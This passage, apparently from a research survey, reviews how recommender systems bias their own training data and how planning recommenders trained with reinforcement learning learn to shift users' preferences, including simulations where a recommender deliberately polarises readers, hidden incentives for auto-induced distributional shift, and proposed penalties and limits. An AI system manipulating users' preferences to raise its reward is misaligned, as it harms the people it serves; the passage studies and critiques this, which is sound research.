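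The gap was almost as large (0.55) when people saw the predicted rating only after the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction mainly affects how people rate their experience, rather than the experience itself. If so, the model receives inaccurate ratings from people whose tastes have hardly changed, and the phrase "manipulate consumer preferences" in the journal article's title is too strong for this experiment.

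Other viewers read that the recommender was still in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Their ratings after high and low predictions differed by only 0.25 stars, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that people discount a system they trust less, which is plausible, but the published averages and spreads don't establish it. The gaps with and without this warning differ by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the difference could easily be chance.

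The second experiment used a working recommender, which chose a television show for each of 197 people and predicted their rating. The researchers showed the prediction unaltered, showed it 1.5 stars too high or too low, or withheld it. Relative to the original predictions, ratings were 0.52 stars higher in the group shown high predictions than in the group shown low ones, or 0.17 stars per star of difference in the display. Showing the unaltered prediction did not change the average rating. The damage to the data therefore comes from wrong predictions, since a pull towards a correct one doesn't change the rating.

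In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 30 jokes shown with predicted ratings that were 0.5 to 1.5 stars too high or too low. Their ratings moved roughly in proportion to the alteration, by 0.35 stars for each star. The correlation between alteration and rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, although chance accounts for some of that range. The 2022 review gives 0.35 as the general figure, while the television experiments suggest an effect about half to two-thirds that size.

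A swayed rating might be only a careless answer, because the person has no money at stake. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), by the same team, tested this by letting people buy digital songs at a price they named, from 0 to 99 cents. According to the study's appendix, each extra star displayed raised the price by about 3.5 cents when the ratings were random and by 2.2 cents when the researchers had altered real predictions. In a third experiment, people had to listen to a sample before naming a price, and each star still added 2.0 cents.

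The team's 2022 review says that a star raises the price by almost 20%, while the team's figure in the Carlson School article *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) is 10–15%. Under the usual interpretation, the logarithmic models in the appendix give about 18%, 13% and 10% for the three experiments, so the higher published figure fits only the experiment with random ratings. Even the lowest estimate suggests that training on purchases instead of ratings would not avoid the problem.

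Apart from the MovieLens study, all of these experiments come from one team of four researchers, working with paid volunteers. The effect went in the same direction for television, songs and jokes, but its size on a live service could be quite different.

### What happens when the model retrains

Suppose a film is truly worth 3 stars to its viewers, but the service shows it as 4. Assume that the pull is 0.35 stars per star, as in the joke experiment:

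new rating = true value + 0.35 × (displayed rating − true value)

Viewers then give the film 3.35 on average. If the model retrains on those ratings alone, the service will show the film as 3.35, the next viewers will rate it 3.12, and the viewers after them 3.04. The error shrinks by almost two-thirds each time, and it would shrink faster if the pull were as weak as in the television experiments.

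Keeping older data slows the recovery. Suppose the original 4 came from 100 early ratings by unusually keen fans, and the service collects 100 new ratings before each retraining. After ten retrainings, the service would still show a rating of 3.23 for the film, compared with 3.09 without any pull.

Unlike a one-off error, an error with a lasting cause does not fade. Suppose the service adds a star to whatever the model predicts, because it earns more from this film. The first viewers see a rating of 4 and give 3.35. The service then shows 4.35, the next viewers give 3.47, and the ratings level off at about 3.54. The extra half star reflects the service's commercial interest, as with the high-commission hotel.

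The limit is 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.54 stars above the true value. The error can't grow indefinitely as long as people move their ratings only part of the way towards the prediction. The 2022 review leaves open whether such biases build up or correct themselves on real services. On those services, the inflated ratings would also affect predictions for other films, because recommenders commonly predict one rating from ratings of similar items.

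The pull also makes the model look more accurate than it is. The prediction of 4 was wrong by a full star, but compared with the average rating of 3.35, it seems wrong by only 0.65. There is a hint of this in the joke experiment, where the standard deviation of ratings around the predictions was 1.07 stars when people saw no prediction and 0.97 when they saw an unaltered one.

### Changing or hiding the prediction

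*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. Participants saw predicted ratings for jokes, some one star too high and others one star too low. The table shows the difference between participants' own ratings in the two cases, after subtracting the original predictions.

| Display | Gap in ratings (stars) |
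|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary (two possible values) | 0.45 |

Every display still had a statistically significant pull on ratings. After adjusting for differences between participants, only the vague graphic and the binary display had a reliably smaller pull than the precise number. Since the displayed predictions differed by two stars, the pull is 0.40 per star for the precise number and 0.24 for the vague graphic. If a service kept adding a star to its predictions, switching from the precise number to the vague graphic would reduce the lasting error from 0.67 to 0.32 stars.

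The benefit seems to come more from showing a rating in one format and collecting it in another than from using graphics. In a second experiment, participants saw either a graphic or a number and answered with either one. The gap was 0.79 when both were numbers and 0.70 when both were graphics, but only 0.49 to 0.55 when the formats differed. A service that shows a bar and asks people to fill in another bar would therefore lose much of the benefit. The 2022 review suggests studying the design Netflix has moved to, which shows a "percent match" and asks for a thumbs up or down.

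Hiding the predicted ratings worked better. The review describes a 2021 experiment in which people saw lists of top recommendations. Lists with predicted ratings produced the usual pull, while lists without them produced no detectable pull, even though people knew the items were recommendations. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the explicit rating causes most or all of the effect.

Removing the predicted rating from the page where people enter their own ratings probably won't stop it from influencing them. In the sitcom experiment, some viewers saw the prediction only before the episode, and it still swayed their ratings at least 20 minutes later. Little research has tested whether the effect lasts for days or weeks. Hiding the prediction also takes away information that helps people choose. The recommendation list still determines which items people rate, and fixing that requires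 other remedies, such as showing some items at random.

The review also raises the question of whether text, such as written reviews, could sway ratings in the same way. This matters for recommenders built on language models, which can praise an item in words without giving it a score.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

If a platform has recorded which prediction each person saw, it can try to remove the pull from the ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues' *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm for this. The simplest correction would reverse the formula from the film example:

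true value = (rating − pull × displayed rating) ÷ (1 − pull)

For a rating of 3.35, a display of 4 and a pull of 0.35, this correctly gives 3.00. But a platform that assumed a pull of 0.2 would get 3.19, and one that assumed 0.5 would get 2.70. Because people differ in how far the display moves them, using a single pull for everyone will correct some ratings too much and others too little.

The pull may not be proportional for large errors either. The 2022 review describes a method by Zhang, Zhao and Lui (2017) based on the assumption that people conform to earlier ratings close to an item's real quality but react against ratings far from it. The method improved predictions somewhat, but the review calls for experiments to test whether people behave this way. The review's only general assessment of after-the-fact corrections is that some "show promise".

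Ratings datasets often lack any record of what the system recommended. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to estimate a recommender's influence from the ratings table alone. They treat the table as the sum of true ratings and ratings that the recommender induced. The table doesn't show which is which, so they have to assume a lot about how the recommender works.

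In their model, the recommender suggests items whose ratings resemble those of items the person already rated. Users accept suggestions with a fixed probability, α, and each round of feedback matters less than the one before. The model also assumes that feedback barely changes a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's ratings relative to those averages. This rules out cases like the inflated film, whose ratings rose for everyone. The table alone gives no way to distinguish that film from one truly worth 3.35 stars.

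A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the table into separate patterns of taste, such as liking horror and disliking romance, and gives each pattern a strength, σ. Under the model's assumptions, feedback strengthens the patterns as follows:

observed σ = true σ ÷ (1 − α × true σ²)

Solving this for the true σ removes the effect of the feedback. With α set to 1, the value Sinha and colleagues used for real data, an observed strength of 0.5 becomes 0.41, and a strength of 2 becomes 0.78. The correction shrinks strong patterns much more than weak ones because recommending similar items reinforces patterns that are already strong.

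To score a dataset, Sinha and colleagues plot the recovered ratings of each item against the observed ones and fit a straight line. They classify ratings far enough from the line as influenced by the recommender, and the score is the share of such ratings. In simulated tables with 1,000 users and 100 items, the score rose with the recommender's true effect. This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated recommender also worked by item similarity.

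The table below gives their scores for several real datasets. The last column shows the share of user-item pairs that have a rating, calculated from the reported numbers of users, items and ratings.

| Dataset | Score | Share of table filled |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two versions | 0.05 and 0.04 | 25% and 24% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | 0.11 | 7% |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | 0.15 | 7% |
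| Netflix | 0.27 | 1% |
| MovieLens, 100K version | 0.28 | 15% |
| MovieLens, 1M version | 0.30 | 6% |
| MovieLens, 10M version | 0.38 | 2% |

The best check is MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to and rated songs. As expected, the score was higher when people could see how often others had downloaded each song. But the score was 0.11 even when people saw no counts and had no recommender, so a score of 0.11 can't mean that a recommender influenced 11% of the ratings.

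Sinha and colleagues say that Jester had no recommender, and they treat the low scores their method gives it as confirmation that the method works. But Adomavicius and colleagues, who took their jokes from Jester, call it a joke recommender system. Its recommendations may have had little influence on the ratings, or the method may have failed to detect their influence.

The rising MovieLens scores are also ambiguous. Sinha and colleagues attribute them to feedback that accumulated over time, but the larger versions also have a much smaller share of their ratings table filled, which could affect the scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since a dataset of food reviews with only 0.05% of its table filled scored 0.12. Beer and wine sites scored between 0.15 and 0.22. Sinha and colleagues suspect that these scores reflect features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. If so, the score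 also responds to tastes that people share without any recommender.

The results for individual items are more encouraging. In 31 of 40 Netflix television shows with several seasons, the first season had a higher score than the second, which makes sense if the service mostly recommends shows from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues left training a recommender on the recovered ratings to future work, so they did not test whether it would inherit less of the old system's influence.

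## Recommenders that plan ahead, and a penalty for shifting preferences

Even a perfect correction of old ratings would remove only an earlier recommender's influence on the data. A recommender can still have an incentive to exploit people if its designers reward it for clicks well into the future. Many recommenders show whatever the user is most likely to click on next. Reinforcement learning can instead train a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible over a whole session or longer. In their 2022 work on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies leading this approach.

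### Giving up a click now to get more later

Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of the cookery videos and 40% of the conspiracy videos that a service shows him. Once the service has shown him one conspiracy video, his chance of clicking on any later one rises to 70% and stays there. The service has two recommendations to make:

| Videos shown | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
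|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Conspiracy, conspiracy | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A short-sighted recommender shows cookery, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A recommender that adds up both clicks shows conspiracy videos, because they make the viewer easier to satisfy. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future clicks, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The recommender still chooses conspiracy videos if 0.4 + 0.7γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.5. Over ten recommendations with no discount, conspiracy videos get 6.7 clicks and cookery gets 5.0.

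The planner has to learn that the viewer's interest rises from 40% to 70%, either by experimenting or from a log in which some viewers happened to see two conspiracy videos. A service that picked videos at random would produce such a log, so the data doesn't have to contain examples of exploitation.

### Pushing readers to one side

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this problem "user tampering". A recommender can learn to tamper if its recommendations affect a user's hidden preferences and the change would raise its expected reward. It actually tampers if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

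In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on, not the click probabilities themselves.

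Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule for how users' preferences change. When the recommender shows partisans an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. The rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on, and then it showed mainly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same three phases with partisan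 users who were not in its training.

Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user if the user's click rate stayed the same. If right-wing articles raised that rate to the limit, the last 15 articles alone would get 11.25 clicks, which is why the recommender sacrifices early clicks.

The recommender simply followed the centrist user's initial preferences, which nothing it showed could shift. It had therefore learned when tampering is worthwhile, and was not just showing everyone a burst of opposing articles.

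A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though another earned similar rewards. But the crude recommender polarised people too, since its ten random choices included about three articles from the opposing side. Its rewards therefore don't show how much a recommender could earn without polarising people.

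The polarisation rule is an assumption, so the simulation can't show that real readers respond this way. It shows that an agent will find the weakness if there is one, though this depends partly on the algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The neural-network versions that industry uses might miss it.

They also examined remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent alters the function that scores it. Most of these remedies assume that the agent's observations don't depend on the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender can't meet this condition because it observes clicks, which depend on the user's preferences. One remaining remedy would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would then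 keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences.

A designer might also want the recommender to manipulate users. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulates users whose political beliefs shift in response to what they see. The model draws on research in which people move toward views close to their own and away from distant ones. Users can also leave the platform. Sparr trained some agents with rewards that encouraged polarisation and others with rewards that encouraged the opposite.

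Here both the users' weakness and the recommender's aim are built in, so the thesis is about deliberate misuse. Sparr concludes that such misuse is a significant concern, but says the thesis isn't meant to prove that it happens now or is even possible with current methods. The depolarising agent is also questionable because it steers people's beliefs without asking them, just as the polarising one does.

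### Selecting for predictable readers

A platform can end up rewarding changes in its users even if it doesn't train any model to plan. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose goal is to predict clicks accurately. It can become more accurate by predicting users better or by making them more predictable. They call a change in the data caused by the algorithm itself "auto-induced distributional shift". The incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the training method gives the model no way to learn to pursue it, but changing the method can reveal it.

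Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. They trained the agents to maximize only their score in the current round, so the agents should never have cooperated. With ordinary training, they almost never did. But agents often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier choices, so it can score well and get copied.

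Next they built a simple news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A neural network predicts what a reader will click on and uses the prediction to choose the top article. Readers of that type then become more likely to return if the article interests them, and their interest in that type of article always increases. This increase imitates the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

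Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that some drift occurs "by construction", so their finding is only that population-based training increased it. A more accurate recommender might cause faster drift anyway, so they also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training still produced more drift above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

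This supports the suggestion that keeping the most profitable versions of a model can have the same effect as planning. The selection step doesn't require information about how the profit arose.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a change it caused would go to another learner. This "context swapping" lowered cooperation in the game to near the ordinary level in most settings, but it did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news recommender. They suggest that the readers had come to differ between copies, so a learner arriving from one copy was badly suited to the next.

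It is unclear whether any of this happens on real platforms. In the abstract of the talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) treats the incentive as established in theory, but asks whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems will act on the incentive.

### Predicting how a new recommender would change people

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate these changes before they deploy a recommender. Their method starts with a log of the slates each user saw and the item the user chose from each. A neural network then predicts a user's next choice from their history.

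The network outputs a set of possible preferences with a probability for each, and a fixed formula, the choice model, converts these into the chance that the user will pick each item. Because the network can predict choices only through this formula, it must find preferences that would explain them in order to predict well. Preferences also change along the way, so it has to learn how earlier slates and choices affect later preferences.

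The trained network can then stand in for users of a recommender that nobody has deployed:

1. The new recommender chooses a slate, given the user's history.
2. The network estimates the user's preferences and simulates a choice.
3. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats the process.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would move. Carroll and colleagues also trained networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and then predict how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. These counterfactual estimates were generally somewhat less accurate.

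The method needs the right choice model, because different preferences can produce the same choices. Carroll and colleagues tested a moderately wrong model and found that the preference estimates remained fairly good. Larger errors made the estimates worse, but they also made the predictions of users' choices less accurate, which a platform could detect in its own data.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle. An item scores 1 for engagement if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one, and their tastes gradually move towards what they expect to get.

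Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes start around 130 degrees. They made these users choose more predictably around 80 degrees, and much more predictably around 270, so a recommender can get the most engagement by moving users to 270. They say they designed the simulation so that a planner would act on this incentive.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Even if we can predict how a recommender will change people's preferences, we still have to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they trust to be fairly harmless, rather than define bad ones. A recommender that shifts preferences in very different ways needs a closer look.

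Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts as baselines. The simpler one is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is natural drift, or how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, this would describe someone who knew everything on offer and chose freely. Nobody can observe such a person, so they instead use the changes that would occur with random slates.

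To measure the distance from a baseline, they take the items the user chose and score them twice, once with the user's current preferences and once with the baseline preferences:

distance = engagement with current preferences − engagement with baseline preferences

The recommender's objective is then its engagement minus a weighted penalty for each distance. Write E for engagement with current preferences, E₀ for engagement with initial preferences and Eₙ for engagement with natural drift:

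objective = E − a(E − E₀) − b(E − Eₙ) = (1 − a − b)E + aE₀ + bEₙ

With both weights at one third, the recommender gives equal weight to satisfying the user's current preferences, their original preferences and the preferences they would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments.

The cookery example shows that a penalty can work over two recommendations but fail over ten. Two conspiracy videos get 1.1 clicks as the viewer's preferences shift, but would have got 0.8 under his initial preferences. The difference, 0.3, measures how far he has moved from those preferences. Subtracting half of it leaves 0.95, so cookery wins with 1.0. Over ten recommendations, the conspiracy videos get 6.7 clicks and would have got 4.0 under his initial preferences. Subtracting half the difference leaves 5.35, which beats the 5.0 clicks from cookery.

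Measuring shifts against natural drift can result in a smaller penalty. If the viewer's interest in conspiracy videos would have risen to 60% by the second round anyway, the distance over two rounds is only 0.1.

### What the penalty did

The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Each column gives the scores of the same chosen items under a different version of the user's preferences.

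| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planner, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the planner got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted recommender by concentrating people's tastes in one region far from where they had started. The score of −0.08 means that, on average, the items these users ended up choosing would not have appealed to them at the start.

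With the penalty, the planner kept people much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was 8% lower than with the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, but 30% lower than with the unpenalised planner, which is the system a profit-seeking platform would have to give up.

They also add up the three columns and report that the unpenalised planner scores 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which in turn scores 40% worse than the penalised planner. The penalised planner's lead is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise this sum. The separate columns are more informative. They show that the penalised planner's items suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it was partly serving preferences that users no longer held. The formula rewards this because it counts a negative distance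 as a bonus.

The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change anyone, yet it pushed people in the same direction as the planner. The distance from initial preferences was 3.72 for the short-sighted recommender and 7.57 for the planner. Each slate affects what users expect to see and therefore what they come to like, whatever the reason for choosing it. A platform that gives up planning therefore has one less motive to change people, but its recommendations still change them. Adding the penalty to a short-sighted recommender helped less than adding it to a planner, because avoiding a harmful change often requires looking ahead.

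### What the past data must cover

The network can forecast how people will respond to a new recommender only if the log contains similar recommendations. In the cookery example, if no viewer has ever seen two conspiracy videos, the log has no record of the 70% click rate. A network trained on that log would have to extrapolate, and might forecast that the planner is harmless.

The past data therefore need both varied slates and varied sequences, including long runs of the same kind of item if the new recommender might produce them. A log from one recommender that always made safe choices would not be enough. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs come from many different recommenders. They expect that real people, whose tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, would require far more data than simulated ones.

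Their own log held 10,000 histories of ten steps each. In half of them, a program picked every slate at random from a set of slates that each covered mostly one kind of item. In the other half, it showed a slate with an even mixture of items 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise. The network accurately forecast what would happen with purely random slates, but this was an easy test because much of the log was already close to random.

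The network's forecasts were least accurate, and too optimistic, for the unpenalised planner, which did the most damage. The network estimated that this planner's items would score 1.28 with users' initial preferences and 2.05 with natural drift, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. For the penalised planner, the errors were all below 0.7.

The network still ranked the two planners correctly. Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised planner entirely on users simulated by the network. When they tested it on the "real" simulated users, its three scores added up to 15.52, compared with 16.05 for the planner trained directly on those users. This is encouraging for platforms, which could hardly train an unsafe recommender on their customers. But a platform that used the network's forecasts to decide whether a single recommender was safe enough, without comparing it with another, could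 easily approve a harmful one.

### Which changes people want

A baseline that sounds neutral still favours some outcomes. Random slates reflect whatever is in the catalogue, so if most of a site's videos are quarrels, "natural" drift will be towards quarrels. Even in the simulation, where the catalogue was perfectly even, random slates moved people from 130 degrees towards 80 because Carroll and colleagues had made users more predictable there. Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but makes every change suspect, including the listener's new love of jazz.

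Ashton and Franklin consider the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but poorly executed. Some people welcome the way a recommender changes their tastes, and a comparison with a random feed can't identify them. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," Ashton and Franklin write. The platform also has to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

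They distinguish several kinds of preferences about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves, without wishing to change. The author who wants to like mushrooms does wish to change, and a recommender that kept serving them other food would keep them stuck with a taste they want to lose. People also care how a change comes about. The same new taste might be welcome if it came from reading and unwelcome if somebody had engineered the change.

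They suggest asking users for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask that person before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether the inference is right.

This proposal needs the kind of forecast that Carroll and colleagues try to make, since nobody can consent to an effect that the platform has not predicted. The two ideas are therefore more compatible than the criticism suggests. The platform would forecast the likely effects, and the user would decide whether they are welcome. A, remaining weakness is that a recommender might change the user's meta-preferences first, although Ashton and Franklin argue that these are more stable than ordinary preferences.

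Carroll and colleagues partly answer the charge that their baselines are arbitrary. They don't claim to have listed every acceptable change, and they accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also point out that choosing an ordinary engagement objective is itself a judgement about changing people's preferences, because it sets the penalty at zero. This is a good argument for having some penalty, but it doesn't help to choose between penalties.

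Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people instead of rewarding a recommender for keeping them as they are. People could then still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. But this approach does not address the side effects of a short-sighted recommender, and their attempt to remove the incentive failed in the news simulation.

### A limit instead of a price

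A penalty puts a price on changing people, and a recommender will pay it if the extra engagement is worth more, as in the ten-round cookery example. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit that no amount of engagement can buy off. At each step, they compare the user's expected preferences under the recommender with those under a baseline:

sum of the distances over all steps ≤ B, and each single distance ≤ δ

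B is a budget for cumulative influence, and δ stops the recommender from using it up too quickly.

Suppose the distance is the change in the viewer's chance of clicking on a conspiracy video. This change is 0.3 in every round after he has seen one. If B is 2, he can spend at most six of the ten rounds in the changed state. The recommender can show cookery three times and then switch, for a total of 6.1 clicks, compared with 6.7 without a limit. Setting δ below 0.3 would rule out the conspiracy videos entirely. The budget alone would still let a planner make the change late in the session, and the new interest would last after the counting had stopped.

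Using expected preferences can also hide influence if a platform applies the formula to all its users at once. A recommender that moved left-wing readers further left and right-wing readers further right by the same amount might leave the average unchanged, and the formula would show no influence. The platform would have to calculate the distance separately for each person.

Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and they do not claim that theirs is neutral. A teaching system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that using no intervention as the baseline works badly where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because a strict limit on shifting preferences would then preserve harmful ones.

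The proposal also requires that people endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it. They make this judgment after the recommender has influenced them, so a recommender that had changed someone thoroughly enough would pass. A limit on influence helps close that gap, while the endorsement requirement catches small changes that people regret. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it leaves the budget, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose.

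A stricter rule would be to accept a recommender only if it does at least as well as doing nothing, judged by each set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran attribute this rule to later work by Carroll and other researchers. They object that doing nothing always passes and might often be the only option that does.

Users could also limit how far their own opinions shift. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less often whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. Suppose we remove social influence from the model and make each new opinion 50% innate opinion, 20% previous opinion and 30% recommendation. If the platform keeps recommending content at 1, a user with an innate opinion of 0 who always clicks will settle at 0.375. If they then stop clicking, their opinion falls to about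 0.11 in one step and continues towards 0.

This lets users choose the baseline, but they have to notice that they are changing. The recovery is also an assumption, since the model always pulls people back towards their innate opinion. Recovery depends, too, on recommendations having no direct effect on people who don't click. In the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans, by Krueger and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues, seeing the recommendation is enough to change someone, so refusing to click would not protect them.

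## Showing items at random to obtain cleaner feedback

A platform can also clean the log its recommender learns from, without changing the recommender's objective. The usual way is to show some items at random and record how people respond, which produces random-exposure data. Suppose the booking site did this on one visit in a hundred, choosing both the hotels and their order at random. The hotel with the high commission would then come first no more often than any other. If it still got more clicks on those visits, the site's favouritism could not be the reason.

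Feedback on random items can look very different from ordinary feedback. On Yahoo's music service, people gave more than three stars out of five to about 40% of the songs they rated in normal use, but to only about 9% of the songs picked at random for them. These shares come from counts in *A General Knowledge Distillation Framework for Counterfactual Recommendation via Uniform Data*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020). A model trained only on the ordinary ratings would greatly overestimate how much people like the songs they haven't rated.

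### Three datasets and the cost of collecting them

Much of the research relies on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ordinary feedback | Random feedback | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 15,400 | 1,000 songs | 311,704 ratings | 54,000 ratings | 15% |
| Coat | 290 | 300 coats | 6,960 ratings | 4,640 ratings | 40% |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 32 million videos | 322 million showings | 1.19 million showings | 0.37% |

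For the Yahoo! R3 dataset, 5,400 of the users each rated ten random songs in a survey. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) collected the Coat dataset for *Recommendations as Treatments* by paying online workers to look through a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random.

In both datasets, people largely chose the ordinary items themselves, so a method that does well on these datasets has corrected for people's own selectiveness. This doesn't show that it can correct for a manipulative logging strategy.

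KuaiRand comes closer to the problem because a recommender chose the ordinary items. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou inserted random videos into selected users' recommendations over 17 days in spring 2022. Each time the system built a list of videos for one of these users, it had a fixed probability of replacing one video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. The users did not know about the replacements. Each saw about 43 random videos on average, compared with about 11,800 ordinary recommendations over the full month that the dataset covers. The pool excluded advertisements and other spam, so we can learn little from the data about how people respond to those.

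On a live platform, random items waste some of users' time and reduce the company's revenue. Kuaishou's insertion probability is secret for commercial reasons. Liu and colleagues recommend showing random items in only a very small share of traffic, such as 1%. In the advertising system they studied, the published counts imply that people clicked on about 1.5% of random advertisements and 2.1% of ordinary ones. If 1% of traffic loses 30% of its clicks, the whole system loses only 0.3% of its clicks.

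### Counting rare clicks for more

Inverse propensity weighting corrects a log by giving more weight to feedback that the system was unlikely to collect. The "propensity" is the chance of observing a particular user's response to a particular item. Schnabel and colleagues use this formula:

estimated average = (1 ÷ number of user-item pairs) × sum, over the observed pairs, of (outcome ÷ propensity)

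The outcome can be a click, a rating or a model's error in predicting a rating. Suppose a site shows one hotel to 90 of its 100 visitors and another to 10. Half of the people who see each hotel click on it.

| Hotel | Times shown | Clicks | Propensity | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often shown | 90 | 45 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Rarely shown | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |

The first hotel got nine times as many raw clicks as the other. The weighted clicks show that each hotel would have got 50 if everybody had seen it. But the estimate for the rarely shown hotel depends on only ten people. If three of them had clicked instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would be 30. If the site had never shown the hotel, there would be no clicks to weight.

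A platform that chooses items at random knows the propensities, but otherwise it has to estimate them. For Yahoo! R3, Schnabel and colleagues did this by comparing how common each rating was in the ordinary data and in a small random sample. High ratings made up 40% of the ordinary data but 9% of the random sample, which implies that people were about seven times as likely to have rated a song they liked as one they didn't. To correct for this, each low rating in the ordinary data has to count about seven times as much as a high one.

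With this weighting, the average squared error in predicting random ratings fell from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo! R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. Much of the improvement on Yahoo! R3 may come from lowering predictions that were too high for nearly every song. That makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't necessarily change the order of the songs, which is mostly what matters for recommendation. In a later comparison on Yahoo! R3, weighting left the quality of the ranking almost unchanged. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) add in *KDCRec* that propensities are hard to estimate accurately in practice.

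### Training on a large log and a small random sample

A random sample is usually too small to train a recommender on its own, so several methods train mainly on the large log and use the sample to correct what the recommender learns.

Bonner and Vasile (2017), in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation*, proposed a method called CausE. It represents each product by two lists of numbers, one learned from the log and one from the random sample. Training minimises

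error on the log + error on the random sample + penalty for differences between the two lists

The penalty lets a small sample correct the log without replacing it. Bonner and Vasile trained CausE on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, counting a five-star rating as a click. On MovieLens, a standard model trained without the sample ranked a clicked film above an unclicked one 75.7% of the time. Adding the sample to the training data raised this to 76.8%, also using propensity weights raised it to 79.2%, and CausE reached 81.4%.

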